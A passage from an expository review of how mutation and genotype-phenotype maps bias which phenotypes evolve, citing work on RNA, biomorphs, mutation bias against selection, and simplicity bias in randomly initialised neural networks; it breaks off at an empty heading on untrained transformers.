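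In a map that assigns phenotypes to genotypes at random, $\phi$ is about equal to the frequency of $p$, so the waiting time is inversely proportional to frequency. The same is true in the ten-bit map when starting from the phenotype with zero leading 1s, because $\phi$ is exactly one fifth of the frequency for every other phenotype.

The derivation assumes that an offspring rarely gets two mutations at once, that all mutations are equally likely, and that all genotypes for $q$ are equally fit. Its strongest assumption is that the average over $q$'s whole neutral set can replace the genotypes actually present. This works best when $NL\mu$ is large, because the population then spreads over many genotypes.

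When $NL\mu$ is well below 1, nearly everyone shares one genotype. The population moves to a new one about every $1/(L\mu\rho)$ generations, where $\rho$ is the robustness of $q$. A large population tries every neighbour many times before it moves, so having more individuals doesn't help it find anything new. Progress depends on the number of genotypes it visits. With an alphabet of $k$ letters, each of these has $(k-1)L\phi$ neighbours with phenotype $p$ on average, which gives

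$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{(k-1)L^2\mu\rho\phi}.$$

The wait no longer depends on the population size, but it is still inversely proportional to $\phi$. Schaper and Louis, in *Genotype networks shape evolution*, note that robustness here speeds up movement through the neutral set but also leaves fewer mutations that change the phenotype. If the mix of new phenotypes stays the same, $\phi$ is proportional to $1-\rho$, and the wait is shortest at $\rho=1/2$. Wagner's argument therefore holds only up to a point in this regime, since a very robust phenotype can have many new phenotypes within reach and still produce them slowly.

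### Simulated populations

Schaper and Louis tested these formulas on populations of 1,000 with 12-letter genotypes, in a map that assigned phenotypes at random. Each formula matched the waiting times in its own regime, and the times changed smoothly between the two regimes.

RNA was a harder test of the formula because neighbouring sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so a population has to drift further before it encounters new shapes. Schaper and Louis found that new shapes appeared more slowly than the formula for large, uniform populations predicts. With one fitted correction to the population size, the formula roughly matched the results for all the shapes. Waiting times for shapes with very similar values of $\phi$ could still differ about tenfold, but this is small compared with the full range, which they estimated at ten orders of magnitude. Many reachable shapes had not appeared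 when the simulations ended.

Martin and colleagues simulated a population of 2,000 biomorphs for 100,000 generations, with every shape equally fit. A common shape averaged about 7 carriers per generation. A rarer one appeared about once in 28 generations, and a third only twice in the whole run. The shapes' frequencies in the map predicted these differences well. In a variant where only tree-like shapes could survive, the viable shapes showed the same trend.

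However, these runs used a very high mutation rate. Each of a genome's nine genes mutated with probability 0.1, so a genome received nearly one mutation per generation on average, and its descendants soon scattered across the map. Global frequency should predict well under those conditions, but a population that mutates more slowly stays closer to where it began.

### Frequency from the current position

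In the ten-bit map, mutation probabilities are proportional to frequency when the starting genotype has no leading 1s, but not when it has five. In that case, a mutation to any of the first five bits leaves only the 1s before it.

| Leading 1s in target | Frequency | $\phi$ from zero leading 1s | $\phi$ from five leading 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | (no change) | 1/10 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/20 | 1/10 |
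| 4 | 1/32 | 1/160 | 1/10 |
| 6 | 1/128 | 1/640 | 1/20 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/5,120 | 1/160 |

Zero leading 1s is 64 times as frequent as six, but from five it is only twice as likely to arise.

Biomorphs depart from the simple rule in a similar way. In the map, 99.997% of the shapes are more than one mutation away from the shape with 261 possible successors. For example, a line that points up needs at least two mutations to point down, because the gene has to pass through zero. Among the shapes that Martin and colleagues found one mutation away, $\phi$ rose with frequency and then levelled off, as it does in the last column of the table. Most of these shapes had a frequency within a factor of 100 of the starting shape's.

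The bias can nearly disappear when the population starts from a rare shape. About nine million of the ten million biomorphs have only two genotypes each, so each of these shapes has at most 36 possible mutations. These mutations typically lead to at least ten different shapes, so none can be far more likely than the rest.

Differences in $\phi$ can also be larger than differences in frequency. The frequencies of one pair of biomorphs differed about 16-fold, but the probabilities of mutating to them from one connected piece of a neutral set differed about 50-fold. Both probabilities were hundreds of times higher than the corresponding frequencies. A neutral set can have more than one such piece because neutral mutations don't always link the whole set. In RNA, for instance, replacing a C–G pair with a G–C pair takes two mutations, and the strand may lose its shape after the first.

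A phenotype's global frequency is a reasonable first estimate of how often mutations will produce it when the current phenotype has a large neutral set and the population has had time to explore that set. To predict which phenotypes will appear next from a particular genotype, we need their frequencies among the mutations available there. In Schaper and Louis's RNA simulations, single mutations could not reach some very common shapes, and four of these shapes appeared only once double mutations became likely.

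### Arrival in bursts

A phenotype can also arrive unevenly, which its average rate doesn't show. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, call a genotype a *portal genotype* if it is one mutation away from the phenotype of interest. The phenotype arises repeatedly while a genetically uniform population has a portal genotype, but not while it has any other genotype.

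They simulated 1,000 RNA strands of 12 letters, with a mutation rate of $\mu=2\times10^{-5}$, in a connected piece of a neutral set containing 1,094 genotypes. A given neighbour arises about every 150 generations, and the population stays on one genotype for about 12,000 generations, so it produces each neighbour about 80 times before it moves on.

They then counted how often one particular new shape arose in each window of 3,000 generations. If arrivals were independent, most counts would be within one standard deviation of the average, but only 0.18% were. The count was too low in 73% of the windows and too high in 27%.

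Bursts occurred even after the researchers scrambled the map, because even then only some genotypes could mutate to the new shape. They were stronger in the real RNA map, where portals cluster. Bursts fade when the population spreads over many genotypes, or when it has fewer individuals than the genome has sites and moves to another genotype before producing every neighbour by mutation. In the RNA map, bursts persisted further into both regimes than the simple theory predicts.

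A burst also makes the size of a fitness advantage less important. If one mutant has a chance $P_1$ of spreading to everyone, the chance that a burst of average size $M$ leads to a takeover is about

$$\frac{MP_1}{1+MP_1}.$$

A phenotype with a 5% fitness advantage has $P_1\approx0.095$, and with $M=80$ its chance of taking over during a burst is about 88%. Doubling the advantage nearly doubles $P_1$ but raises that chance only to 94%. So the time until the phenotype takes over depends mostly on how long the population needs to find a portal.

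### Conditional complexity

We rarely have a full map from which to calculate $\phi$. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, therefore estimate it from the two phenotypes alone. They use the *conditional complexity* $K(y|x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when $x$ is available as an input. If $P(x\to y)$ is the probability that a random mutation turns $x$ into $y$, their bound is

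$$P(x\to y)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(y|x)-b}.$$

The reasoning is like that for the earlier bound on frequency, except that the list now contains only the phenotypes that mutations to $x$'s neutral set produce. A likely outcome must therefore be easy to describe given $x$, either because it is simple or because it resembles $x$.

Dingle and colleagues estimate $\tilde K(y|x)$ by joining the two strings, measuring the complexity of the result and subtracting the complexity of $x$. Take $x=0110100011101100$, which the 1976 Lempel–Ziv method splits into six words. Reading forwards only, three candidates for $y$ add the following:

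- An exact copy of $x$ adds one word.
- Sixteen 0s also add one word, because the method can copy each 0 from the one before it.
- The unrelated string 1111010110010000 adds four words: 1111, 0101, 10010 and 000.

At a joint length of 32, each word adds $\log_2 32=5$ units, so the unrelated string scores 15 units more than the other two. With a slope of 0.32, like the one for RNA shapes earlier, its bound would be about 28 times lower than theirs. A copy of $x$ is the easiest outcome to describe even when $x$ is complex, so the bound would lead us to expect high robustness.

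The 2022 paper tested the bound on the fairly complex shape of a 40-letter RNA sequence. The probability of each new shape fell with its conditional complexity at nearly the predicted rate, while ordinary complexity predicted it poorly. The shape with lower conditional complexity was the more likely one in 86% of pairs produced by random mutation and 79% of pairs picked uniformly from the list of shapes. The corresponding figures for a short protein segment were 79% and 77%, but its starting structure was so simple that ordinary complexity worked almost as well. The RNA result is therefore better evidence that the starting point matters.

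Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested five more maps. The probability of a transition fell significantly as conditional complexity rose for 95% of starting phenotypes in a body-clock model, 92% in a model of seal teeth and 88% in a multiply-and-threshold map with a random table, but for only 39% in a small polyomino model. A lattice model of protein folding was inconclusive because its outcomes fell into two clusters with nothing between them. The bound often had roughly the expected straight-line form, but few cases matched the predicted slope.

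The random table shows no simplicity bias for random inputs. Changing one input bit alters only one term in each output's sum, so many outputs stay the same. Similar phenotypes can therefore be likely successors even without simplicity bias. The correlation was weak, though, at about −0.2.

In the tooth model, "conditional complexity" partly meant the difference in surface complexity between parent and mutant, with no compression, so the result is less direct evidence for the theory, although it shows that small changes were common. The bound is also only an upper limit in every case, and many transitions are far less likely than it allows.

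A population with a complex phenotype may thus produce a slightly altered complex form sooner than a simple but unrelated one. (The starting point may matter in the same way for a neural network that begins training from already trained weights.)

### Survival of the flattest and ascent of the abundant

Frequent phenotypes can also win by being robust, an effect that biologists call *survival of the flattest*. Suppose that offspring receive $U$ mutations on average and that every mutation that changes the phenotype is fatal. A phenotype with fitness $F$ and robustness $\rho$ then grows in proportion to

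$$Fe^{-U(1-\rho)}.$$

For example, one phenotype might have fitness 1.1 and robustness 0.2, and another fitness 1 and robustness 0.7. At $U=0.1$ the fitter phenotype has the higher growth factor, 1.02 compared with 0.97. At $U=1$ its growth factor is lower, 0.49 compared with 0.74, because too many of its offspring die.

This effect occurs only when the mutation rate is high and both phenotypes are present. The arrival of the frequent requires neither condition, because the rarer phenotype loses by appearing too late or not at all. Schaper and Louis saw both effects in the same RNA simulations, where the rarer phenotype was also the less robust one.

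In 2008, Matthew Cowperthwaite and colleagues used the phrase *ascent of the abundant* for a broader hypothesis, that evolution yields phenotypes with many genotypes even when other phenotypes are fitter. This could happen because the rarer phenotype arrives late or because it is fragile. A simulation could separate the two causes by starting with equal numbers of both phenotypes. A fitter phenotype that had previously lost only because it arrived late should now usually win, while one that had lost because it was fragile should still lose at a high mutation rate.

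## When bias overrides natural selection

How often a frequent phenotype evolves instead of a fitter, rarer one depends on the size of the bias, the difference in fitness, and how many mutations the population produces. But for much of the twentieth century, population geneticists thought mutation bias could hardly affect the outcome.

### Mutation as a weak force

Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics, treated mutation and selection as opposing pressures on a variant's frequency. Suppose mutation produces a variant at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per generation, and the variant's fitness is 1% lower. The two pressures balance when the variant makes up about $10^{-5}/0.01$, or 0.1%, of the population. Mutation rates are usually far smaller than differences in fitness, so on this argument mutation could set the direction of evolution only if mutation rates were extremely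 high or selection were absent.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to a variant that is worse than what the population already has. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, considered a population that can improve in two ways, neither of which is present yet. Selection favours both improvements, so mutation only has to produce one of them first and doesn't have to overcome selection.

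### The odds when mutations are rare

Variant 1 arises more often, and variant 2 is fitter. Their advantages over the current phenotype are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a mutation produces them with probabilities $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$.

1. If the population produces $M$ mutations per generation, variant 1 arises $M\phi_1$ times per generation.
2. Most new mutants die out by chance, even beneficial ones. Haldane showed in 1927 that a mutant with a small advantage $s$ spreads to everyone with a probability of about $2s$.
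3. Variant 1 therefore makes a successful start $2M\phi_1s_1$ times per generation, and variant 2 does so $2M\phi_2s_2$ times.
4. If mutations are so rare that one variant takes over before the other makes a successful start, the odds that variant 1 wins are the ratio of these rates:

$$\frac{P_1}{P_2}=\frac{\phi_1}{\phi_2}\times\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Suppose variant 1 is 100 times as likely to arise as variant 2, but its selective advantage is only 0.01, compared with 0.05 for variant 2. The odds that variant 1 becomes fixed instead of variant 2 are $100\times0.01/0.05$, or 20 to 1, even though it is less fit.

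Doubling a variant's mutation probability changes the odds as much as doubling its fitness advantage. But the effect of fitness is limited, because a variant's probability of spreading cannot exceed 1. In this example, variant 1 spreads about 2% of the times it arises. Even if variant 2 were so fit that it spread every time it arose, the odds would still favor variant 1 by about 2 to 1.

*Climbing Mount Probable* (Stoltzfus and Yampolsky, 2009) reports simulations in which the more common variant had a fitness advantage of 0.01 and the rarer one 0.02. In populations of 1,000, the odds for the more common variant were about half the mutation bias, as the formula predicts. In populations of ten, chance outweighed the difference in fitness, and the odds equalled the mutation bias.

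Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, then strengthened selection by raising the larger advantage from 0.001 to 0.2 while keeping the ratio of the advantages the same. This had no effect on the odds. Lowering the mutation rate brought the results closer to the formula. If mutation worked by pushing against selection, stronger selection or rarer mutation should have weakened mutation's influence.

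The effect of bias can also accumulate over many steps. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky describe simulations in which a model protein acquired roughly 100 beneficial mutations. A modest bias between two classes of DNA change, similar to biases inferred for real species, substantially altered which amino acids the protein ended up with.

### Larger supplies of mutations

The formula assumes that one variant finishes spreading before the other makes a successful start. In a large population this assumption often fails, because a variant with a small advantage spreads slowly. In a population of 100,000, variant 1 needs about $\ln(Ns_1)/s_1\approx700$ generations after a successful start to reach half the population. Until then, most individuals still have the original phenotype and can produce variant 2. If variant 2 makes a successful start in that time, it will usually overtake variant 1.

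A rough calculation for an asexual population shows how quickly this changes the result. The advantages are still 0.01 and 0.05, and variant 1 is still 100 times as likely to arise.

| Variant 1 arises | Variant 2 arises | Chance that variant 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| once in 100 generations | once in 10,000 generations | 5% |
| once in 10 generations | once in 1,000 generations | 11% |
| once a generation | once in 100 generations | 52% |
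| 10 times a generation | once in 10 generations | over 99% |

Mutation bias can stop determining which variant wins well before the mutation supply is high enough for both variants to arise every generation. Once both do arise every generation, the fitter one almost always wins. Stoltzfus says there is no general mathematical solution for competition between simultaneous mutants, but in his simulations the bias still affected the outcome in populations of up to a million when one variant's selective advantage was only twice the other's.

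The bias also loses its effect if both variants are already present when they become useful. Biologists call such variants *standing variation*. When Stoltzfus and Yampolsky started a population of 10,000 with 50 carriers of each variant, mutation bias made essentially no difference. With 50 carriers, the fitter variant would die out by chance only about 13% of the time, and otherwise it outgrows its rival. Stoltzfus compares this to a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, where a customer who prefers cherry can always have it. When mutations are rare, evolution is more like a sushi conveyor, where the customer accepts or rejects each dish as it passes and may fill up on the more common one.

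However, phenotype bias affects which variants are present at the start. Schaper and Louis estimate that a varied population is likely to contain a phenotype already if $\phi$ is above about $1/M$, or 1% with 100 mutations per generation. Mutation probabilities in RNA vary over many orders of magnitude, so most of the rarer shapes would be missing from such a population.

### Leaving the first peak

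A *fitness peak* is a phenotype from which no single mutation leads to a fitter one. If variant 1 takes over but can mutate directly into the fitter variant 2, it isn't a peak, and the population will eventually improve again. If it can't, the population has to pass through a less fit phenotype, usually the original one, to reach variant 2.

Escaping variant 1 is very difficult when mutations are rare. In a population of 500 where variant 1 has an advantage of 0.02, an individual that reverts to the original phenotype has a chance of roughly one in ten billion of taking over. The population could also escape without a takeover, if a reverted individual's descendants produce variant 2 before they die out, or if one offspring gets both mutations at once. These events happen more often in a population with more mutations, so escape is easier in the same conditions that weaken the bias.

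While mutants compete, the population can still change course as long as some individuals have the original phenotype. When both variants arise every generation or are present from the start, the fitter one usually wins directly, so there is no first peak to leave. (If it happens to die out from standing variation, the population has to wait for mutation again.)

Even a very rare variant will eventually appear in a population. But in the longest RNA simulations by Schaper and Louis, over 42% of the reachable shapes still hadn't appeared after two billion generations. *Free fitness* describes the long-run balance between fitness and frequency, so it is poor at predicting what such a population does before it reaches that balance.

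### Two-peak experiments in RNA and biomorphs

The odds formula treats mutation probabilities as fixed, whereas in a real map they change as the population drifts through a neutral set. Schaper and Louis tested this effect with 1,000 RNA strands of 12 letters. The strands started with one shape and could evolve into either of two fitter ones. Mutations produced the more common of these two shapes with probability 0.067 and the rarer with probability 0.0015, a ratio of about 45. No single mutation led from one of the two to the other. The more common shape always had a fitness advantage of 0.002, while the rarer shape's advantage varied.

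The more common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rarer one was much fitter. A higher mutation rate made the population more likely to find the rarer shape, whatever its fitness. But survival of the flattest also worked against the rarer shape at high mutation rates, so the runs with less mutation are better evidence that it lost because it arrived late.

Martin and colleagues did the same with a population of 500 biomorphs. The more common target was about 50 times as likely to arise as the other, and every figure except the starting one and the two targets was lethal. Mutations were fairly rare, at 0.45 per generation across the population ($9\mu N=0.45$), and selection was strong ($Ns\ge10$, so each target had a selective advantage of at least 0.02). They ran 1,000 simulations for each pair of advantages and stopped each one when a target reached 70% of the population.

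The fitter figure rarely took over at any combination of advantages tested. It usually hadn't appeared by the time the more common figure took over. When it did appear, it was likely to take over, so selection was working normally on the variants available. The fitter figure's chances improved slightly when the more common figure had only a small advantage, because that figure then took longer to spread.

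Neither study reports how many times larger the rarer target's advantage must be for it to win more often. The odds formula gives a ratio of about 45 for the RNA pair, which means the rarer target would need an advantage of about 0.09. For the biomorphs, there may be no such ratio. With an advantage of 0.02, the more common figure succeeds about 4% of the times it arises, so it would win about 2 to 1 even against a rival that always succeeded. These estimates are approximate because phenotypes arrive in bursts in both maps. Martin and colleagues found that varying the advantages mattered less than it did in Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's simpler model.

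### Peaks in larger landscapes

Both experiments used targets that couldn't mutate into each other, which made it very hard for a population to leave the first one it reached. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, studied how common such dead ends are when every phenotype gets a random fitness. Suppose a connected piece of a neutral set has $\epsilon$ different phenotypes one mutation away. It is a peak only if its own phenotype is the fittest of these $\epsilon+1$, and each is equally likely to be the fittest, so

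$$P(\text{peak})=\frac{1}{\epsilon+1}.$$

A piece with one neighbouring phenotype is a peak half the time, and a piece with 99 is a peak 1% of the time. But peaks with more neighbours tend to be higher, because a peak must be fitter than every neighbour. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average height of a peak with $\epsilon$ neighbouring phenotypes is $(\epsilon+1)/(\epsilon+2)$, or 0.67 for one neighbour and 0.99 for 99.

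Adding up these probabilities accurately predicted the average number of peaks in nine maps, including RNA folding, models of proteins, and a map based on measurements of which RNA sequences bind to which proteins. Large pieces usually have more neighbours, so a population with a frequent phenotype is less likely to be stuck than the two-peak experiments might suggest.

Srivastava and colleagues also simulated populations that moved only to equally fit or fitter genotypes. These populations ended on high peaks more often than expected from the share of high peaks in the landscape. The arrival of the frequent may be one reason, since low peaks tend to have small neutral sets and mutations seldom produce them. If so, bias can help a population avoid poor outcomes. But higher peaks are also easier to reach in landscapes where all genotypes have the same number of neighbours, so the study doesn't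 establish how much the bias contributes.

The random fitnesses are a baseline, but in nature similar phenotypes may have similar fitness. Even if a path of improvements exists, a population may not find it in a reasonable time. In maps where each piece has few neighbours, there is often no such path to the fittest phenotype.

### Adaptation in organisms

Manrubia and colleagues point out that the role of variation is hard to establish in nature because we usually see only the final outcome, not what would have happened if other variants had arisen. Experiments avoid this problem by letting many populations adapt from the same starting point.

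Stoltzfus and Yampolsky reanalysed an experiment of this kind by Darin Rokyta and colleagues on viruses that infect bacteria. One class of DNA change was about 12 times as common as another in these viruses. The observed adaptations were 21 times as likely under a model that included such differences as under one that left them out. In another experiment, which Stoltzfus describes, a virus adapted in the presence of a chemical that causes mutations. Mutations that cut a protein short evolved 11 times, each time through the kind of DNA change that the chemical favours. He also cites work on the bacterium *E. coli* that compared a normal strain with two whose defects raise the mutation rate. Experiments like these are especially useful because the researchers, rather than the organism's past evolution, set the bias.

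In 2022, Alejandro Cano and colleagues looked for the same effect in thousands of adaptive amino acid changes in baker's yeast, *E. coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. In all three species, each kind of mutation appeared among the adaptive changes roughly in proportion to how often it arose. The odds formula predicts this if fitness advantages don't depend on the kind of mutation. However, the model predicted the individual changes much better in some species than in others. In their simulations, differences in how often mutations arose had less influence on adaptation as populations produced more mutations.

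These studies are good evidence for the odds formula, but they concern *mutation bias*, in which some DNA changes happen more often than others, rather than phenotype bias. Both affect $\phi$, so the same formula should apply, but the differences were about tenfold in the experiments and are far larger in RNA maps. Nobody has yet tested in living organisms whether a phenotype with a large neutral set beats a fitter one with a small set.

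Research on the wings of fruit flies and their relatives comes closer, because it measures form directly. In 2017, David Houle and colleagues used measurements of more than 50,000 wings to compare the variation that new mutations produce with the differences that evolved between species over 40 million years. The features that mutations varied most had also evolved fastest, and the relationship was surprisingly strong. But the wings had evolved far more slowly than the available variation allowed. The arrival of the frequent is therefore a poor explanation, because it depends on a shortage of suitable mutations.

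### Did selection produce the bias?

Selection could explain the fly wings if it shaped development itself. For example, if it had long favoured changes in certain features, flies might have evolved so that mutations affect those features more. Mutation and divergence would then match because both reflect past selection. Erik Svensson and David Berger made this general point in a 2019 review, which found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptation. They accepted that mutation bias can interact with selection in small populations with little standing variation, but said that standard theory already allows for this.

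The restriction to small populations is too strong. Whether bias overrides selection depends on how many relevant mutations the population produces, which depends on the mutation rate and $\phi$ as well as on the number of individuals. The point about standing variation is correct, and Yampolsky and Stoltzfus made it themselves.

Whether the effect is new to evolutionary theory is mostly a historical question. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky argue that the founders of the standard theory assumed that populations already contain the variation they need, and so had no reason to consider which variant arises first. They also acknowledge that molecular biologists had used models that treat mutation and takeover as separate steps for 40 years.

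Even if selection shaped a bias, this wouldn't contradict the odds formula, which uses a population's current mutation probabilities, whatever caused them. It would affect how we explain the outcome, because the bias would then be an indirect effect of selection and not an alternative to it.

Isaac Salazar-Ciudad objects to the word "bias". He argues that biologists imagine a range of possible forms, including some that development would never produce, and are then surprised when those forms don't appear. Dingle and colleagues accept this point about development, but they use "bias" for the measurable fact that evenly spread mutations produce an uneven spread of phenotypes.

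## Simple functions from random network weights

In a neural network, the counterpart of an uneven spread of phenotypes is an uneven *prior over functions*, the probability $P(f)$ that the network computes each function $f$ with random weights, before training. To measure it, researchers draw every weight from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero, and record which function the network computes. They repeat this many times and count how often each function comes up.

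### Ten billion random networks

Functions are easiest to count for a network with a few yes-or-no inputs, because a short table can list the output for every input. Seven binary inputs have $2^7=128$ possible settings, so 128 bits, one per setting, specify a function, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, possible functions. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would have less than one chance in $10^{18}$ of giving any function twice.

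Valle Pérez made this measurement in the 2018 paper that proposed the bias. The network had two layers of 40 *ReLU* units between its inputs and its output. (A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and outputs 0 otherwise.) With suitable weights it can compute almost any of the $2^{128}$ functions. But in samples of up to ten billion random networks, the same functions kept coming up, and the $r$-th most common one had a probability close to

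$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the distribution of the weights made very little difference to the fit.

All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression and with how little its output changes when the input does. In a larger test, random image-recognition networks labelled 1,000 photographs, and the more probable labellings had simpler boundaries between the labels.

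### The typical random function

If the formula holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, those ranked between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ together have about 1/128 of the total probability, whatever $k$ is. Half of the total therefore belongs to functions ranked beyond $2^{64}$, each with a probability below $10^{-21}$. As in other maps, complex functions can make up in number for their low individual probabilities. (Nobody can check the formula at such high ranks by sampling.)

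Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by grouping functions by complexity. The number of functions grows as $2^K$ with complexity $K$, so if each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability, as with the strings discussed earlier. The team drew $10^8$ sets of weights for a ten-layer network with seven inputs, scored each 128-bit function by its Lempel–Ziv complexity, and found a nearly flat distribution of complexities. If every function were equally likely, about half would have the maximum complexity under an ideal compression method.

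This balance breaks if probability falls even slightly more slowly, for example as $2^{-\alpha K}$ with $\alpha=0.9$. The total probability at each complexity level then grows as $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. An extra 100 bits of complexity make a single function $2^{90}$ times less likely, but they make all functions at that level together $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times more likely. A network can therefore be strongly biased toward individual simple functions and still nearly always compute a complex one.

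### Large initial weights

Earlier researchers couldn't vary the bias much, so it was hard for them to tell whether the bias or some other property made networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues varied it by using units that apply tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When the weights are large, most of these units output values near −1 or 1, and a small change in the input can switch some of them from one to the other. Small differences then grow from layer to layer, a regime that physicists call chaotic.

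ReLU networks don't behave this way. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with no added constants multiplies its output by a fixed positive number, so a yes-or-no answer based on the output's sign doesn't change. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes a ReLU network as nearly identical to a tanh network whose initial weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w=1$.

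Mingard and colleagues raised $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8. They estimate that at $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is $2^{-128}$, so even these functions had probabilities of around $3\times10^{-14}$. This advantage was too small to offset the much larger number of complex functions, so random networks overwhelmingly computed complex ones.

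They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input settings and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit all the training examples, and picking one of these at random does no better than guessing on the test. On simple targets, networks that started with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer errors than those that started with $\sigma_w=8$. The $\sigma_w=1$ networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ networks usually learned a more complex one. The gap in errors narrowed as the target became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A bias toward simplicity helps only when the target is simple. No learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible targets, a result known as the *no free lunch* theorem.

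In another experiment, they set a limit on complexity and discarded every learned function above it. An unbiased learner made steadily more errors as the limit rose above the target's complexity, because the limit then allowed more incorrect functions that fit the data. Raising the limit made little difference for the network with $\sigma_w=1$, because it seldom found complex functions anyway.

Larger $\sigma_w$ also led to more errors on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. However, the size of the initial weights also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the prior.

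### Wide networks and insensitive functions

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that the functions computed by very wide random ReLU networks tend to be insensitive to changes in their input. They considered networks that classify strings of $n$ bits by the sign of the output. An informal version of their argument goes as follows:

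1. Flipping one input bit shifts the output by a random amount. The average squared shift is at most about $4/n$ of the output's own average square.
2. If the shifts are independent, their squares add up on average, so $h$ flips give a total of at most about $4h/n$.
3. Changing the sign takes a shift about as large as the output itself. That requires $4h/n\approx1$, or at least about $n/4$ flips.

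The full proof establishes that the number of random flips needed grows in proportion to $n$, and simulations put it at about $n/3$. Well-chosen flips work much faster. The nearest string with a different classification is on average at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}$$

flips away. With 1,000 inputs, this means about five well-chosen flips or 330 random ones. If all functions were equally likely, one well-chosen flip or about two random ones would be enough.

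Some simple functions are very sensitive to their input. *Parity*, which indicates whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has a very short description, but flipping any input bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability falls exponentially with $n$. Parity is therefore another simple output whose frequency is far below the upper bound, in this case because of its sensitivity.

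The theorem concerns long inputs. For $n=7$ the formula gives a minimum of 0.76 flips, which every function meets, so the theorem doesn't explain the seven-input measurements or conflict with the flat distribution over complexity that Mingard and colleagues found in them.

### Distinctions lost between layers

A simpler machine shows how depth can favour simple functions. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) studies networks with $k$ binary inputs and $k$ nodes in each layer below the output. Each node applies a random logical rule to all $k$ values from the layer below, and every possible rule is equally likely. For two inputs, the exact probabilities are as follows.

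| Function of two inputs | How many | Each, with no extra layers | Each, with one | Each, with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or always 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
| One row in the table differs from the other three, such as "both are 1" | 8 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Two 0s and two 1s, such as "copy the first" | 6 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

Adding a layer to the bottom of the machine sends each of the $2^k$ input settings to a random row of the old function's table, and the new function copies the value in that row. Some rows get copied several times and others not at all. If no row with a 1 gets copied, the function becomes constant and stays constant as more layers are added. The same calculation describes genetic drift in a population of $2^k$ individuals, where every offspring in each generation copies a random parent, until all the individuals carry the same variant.

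Constant functions dominate beyond a depth of about $2^k$ layers. Before that, every number of 1s in the table, other than none and all, becomes roughly equally likely. With four inputs, 16 functions have a single 1 and 12,870 have eight, so each function with a single 1 is roughly 800 times as likely as each function with eight. Mingard and colleagues found the same balance between probability and number of functions.

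Fink measures simplicity only by the number of 1s among a function's outputs. For two inputs, "copy the first input" and "exactly one input is 1" both output 1 in two of the four cases and are equally likely at any depth, even though the second changes its answer whenever either input changes. So the theory explains why outputs tend to be mostly 0s or mostly 1s, but not why they would have regular patterns.

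Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying irreversible rules generally produces simplicity. In tanh networks with large weights, however, extra layers make the functions more complex.

### Components that raise or lower complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many network designs by evaluating networks with random weights on a grid of input points. They used sine waves and polynomials to give two measures of how quickly the output varied across the grid, and they also measured how well the output compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

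| Design choice | What it is | Effect on random functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | Output is the sum if positive, otherwise 0 | Simple at any depth or weight size |
| tanh, sine or bell-curve units | Output levels off, oscillates or peaks | Much more complex with more layers or larger weights |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
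| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Simple at any depth |
| Multiplicative interactions | Multiply values inside the network by each other | More complex |
| Width | Number of units in a layer | None |

They also built a network that adds up sine waves of fixed, evenly spaced frequencies, and whose weights set the strength and phase shift of each wave. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless because nothing favoured one way of filling the gaps between training examples over another.

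The choice of units affected what trained networks learned. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label switch more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in all three versions but generalised only in the easiest. Some networks with other units solved all three once the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant, which was larger for the harder versions. Multiplying the inputs changes the bias without changing the weights, though it still alters the gradients, so it partly addresses the concern about the experiments with large $\sigma_w$.

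A second task paired handwritten digits with a coloured band, and either the digit or the colour was enough to predict the correct answer during training. Networks with a strong bias toward simplicity mostly learned the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias learned the digit best, and those with a weaker bias did worse. Networks with some kinds of unit failed the arithmetic task at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target wasn't always enough.

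### Untrained transformers

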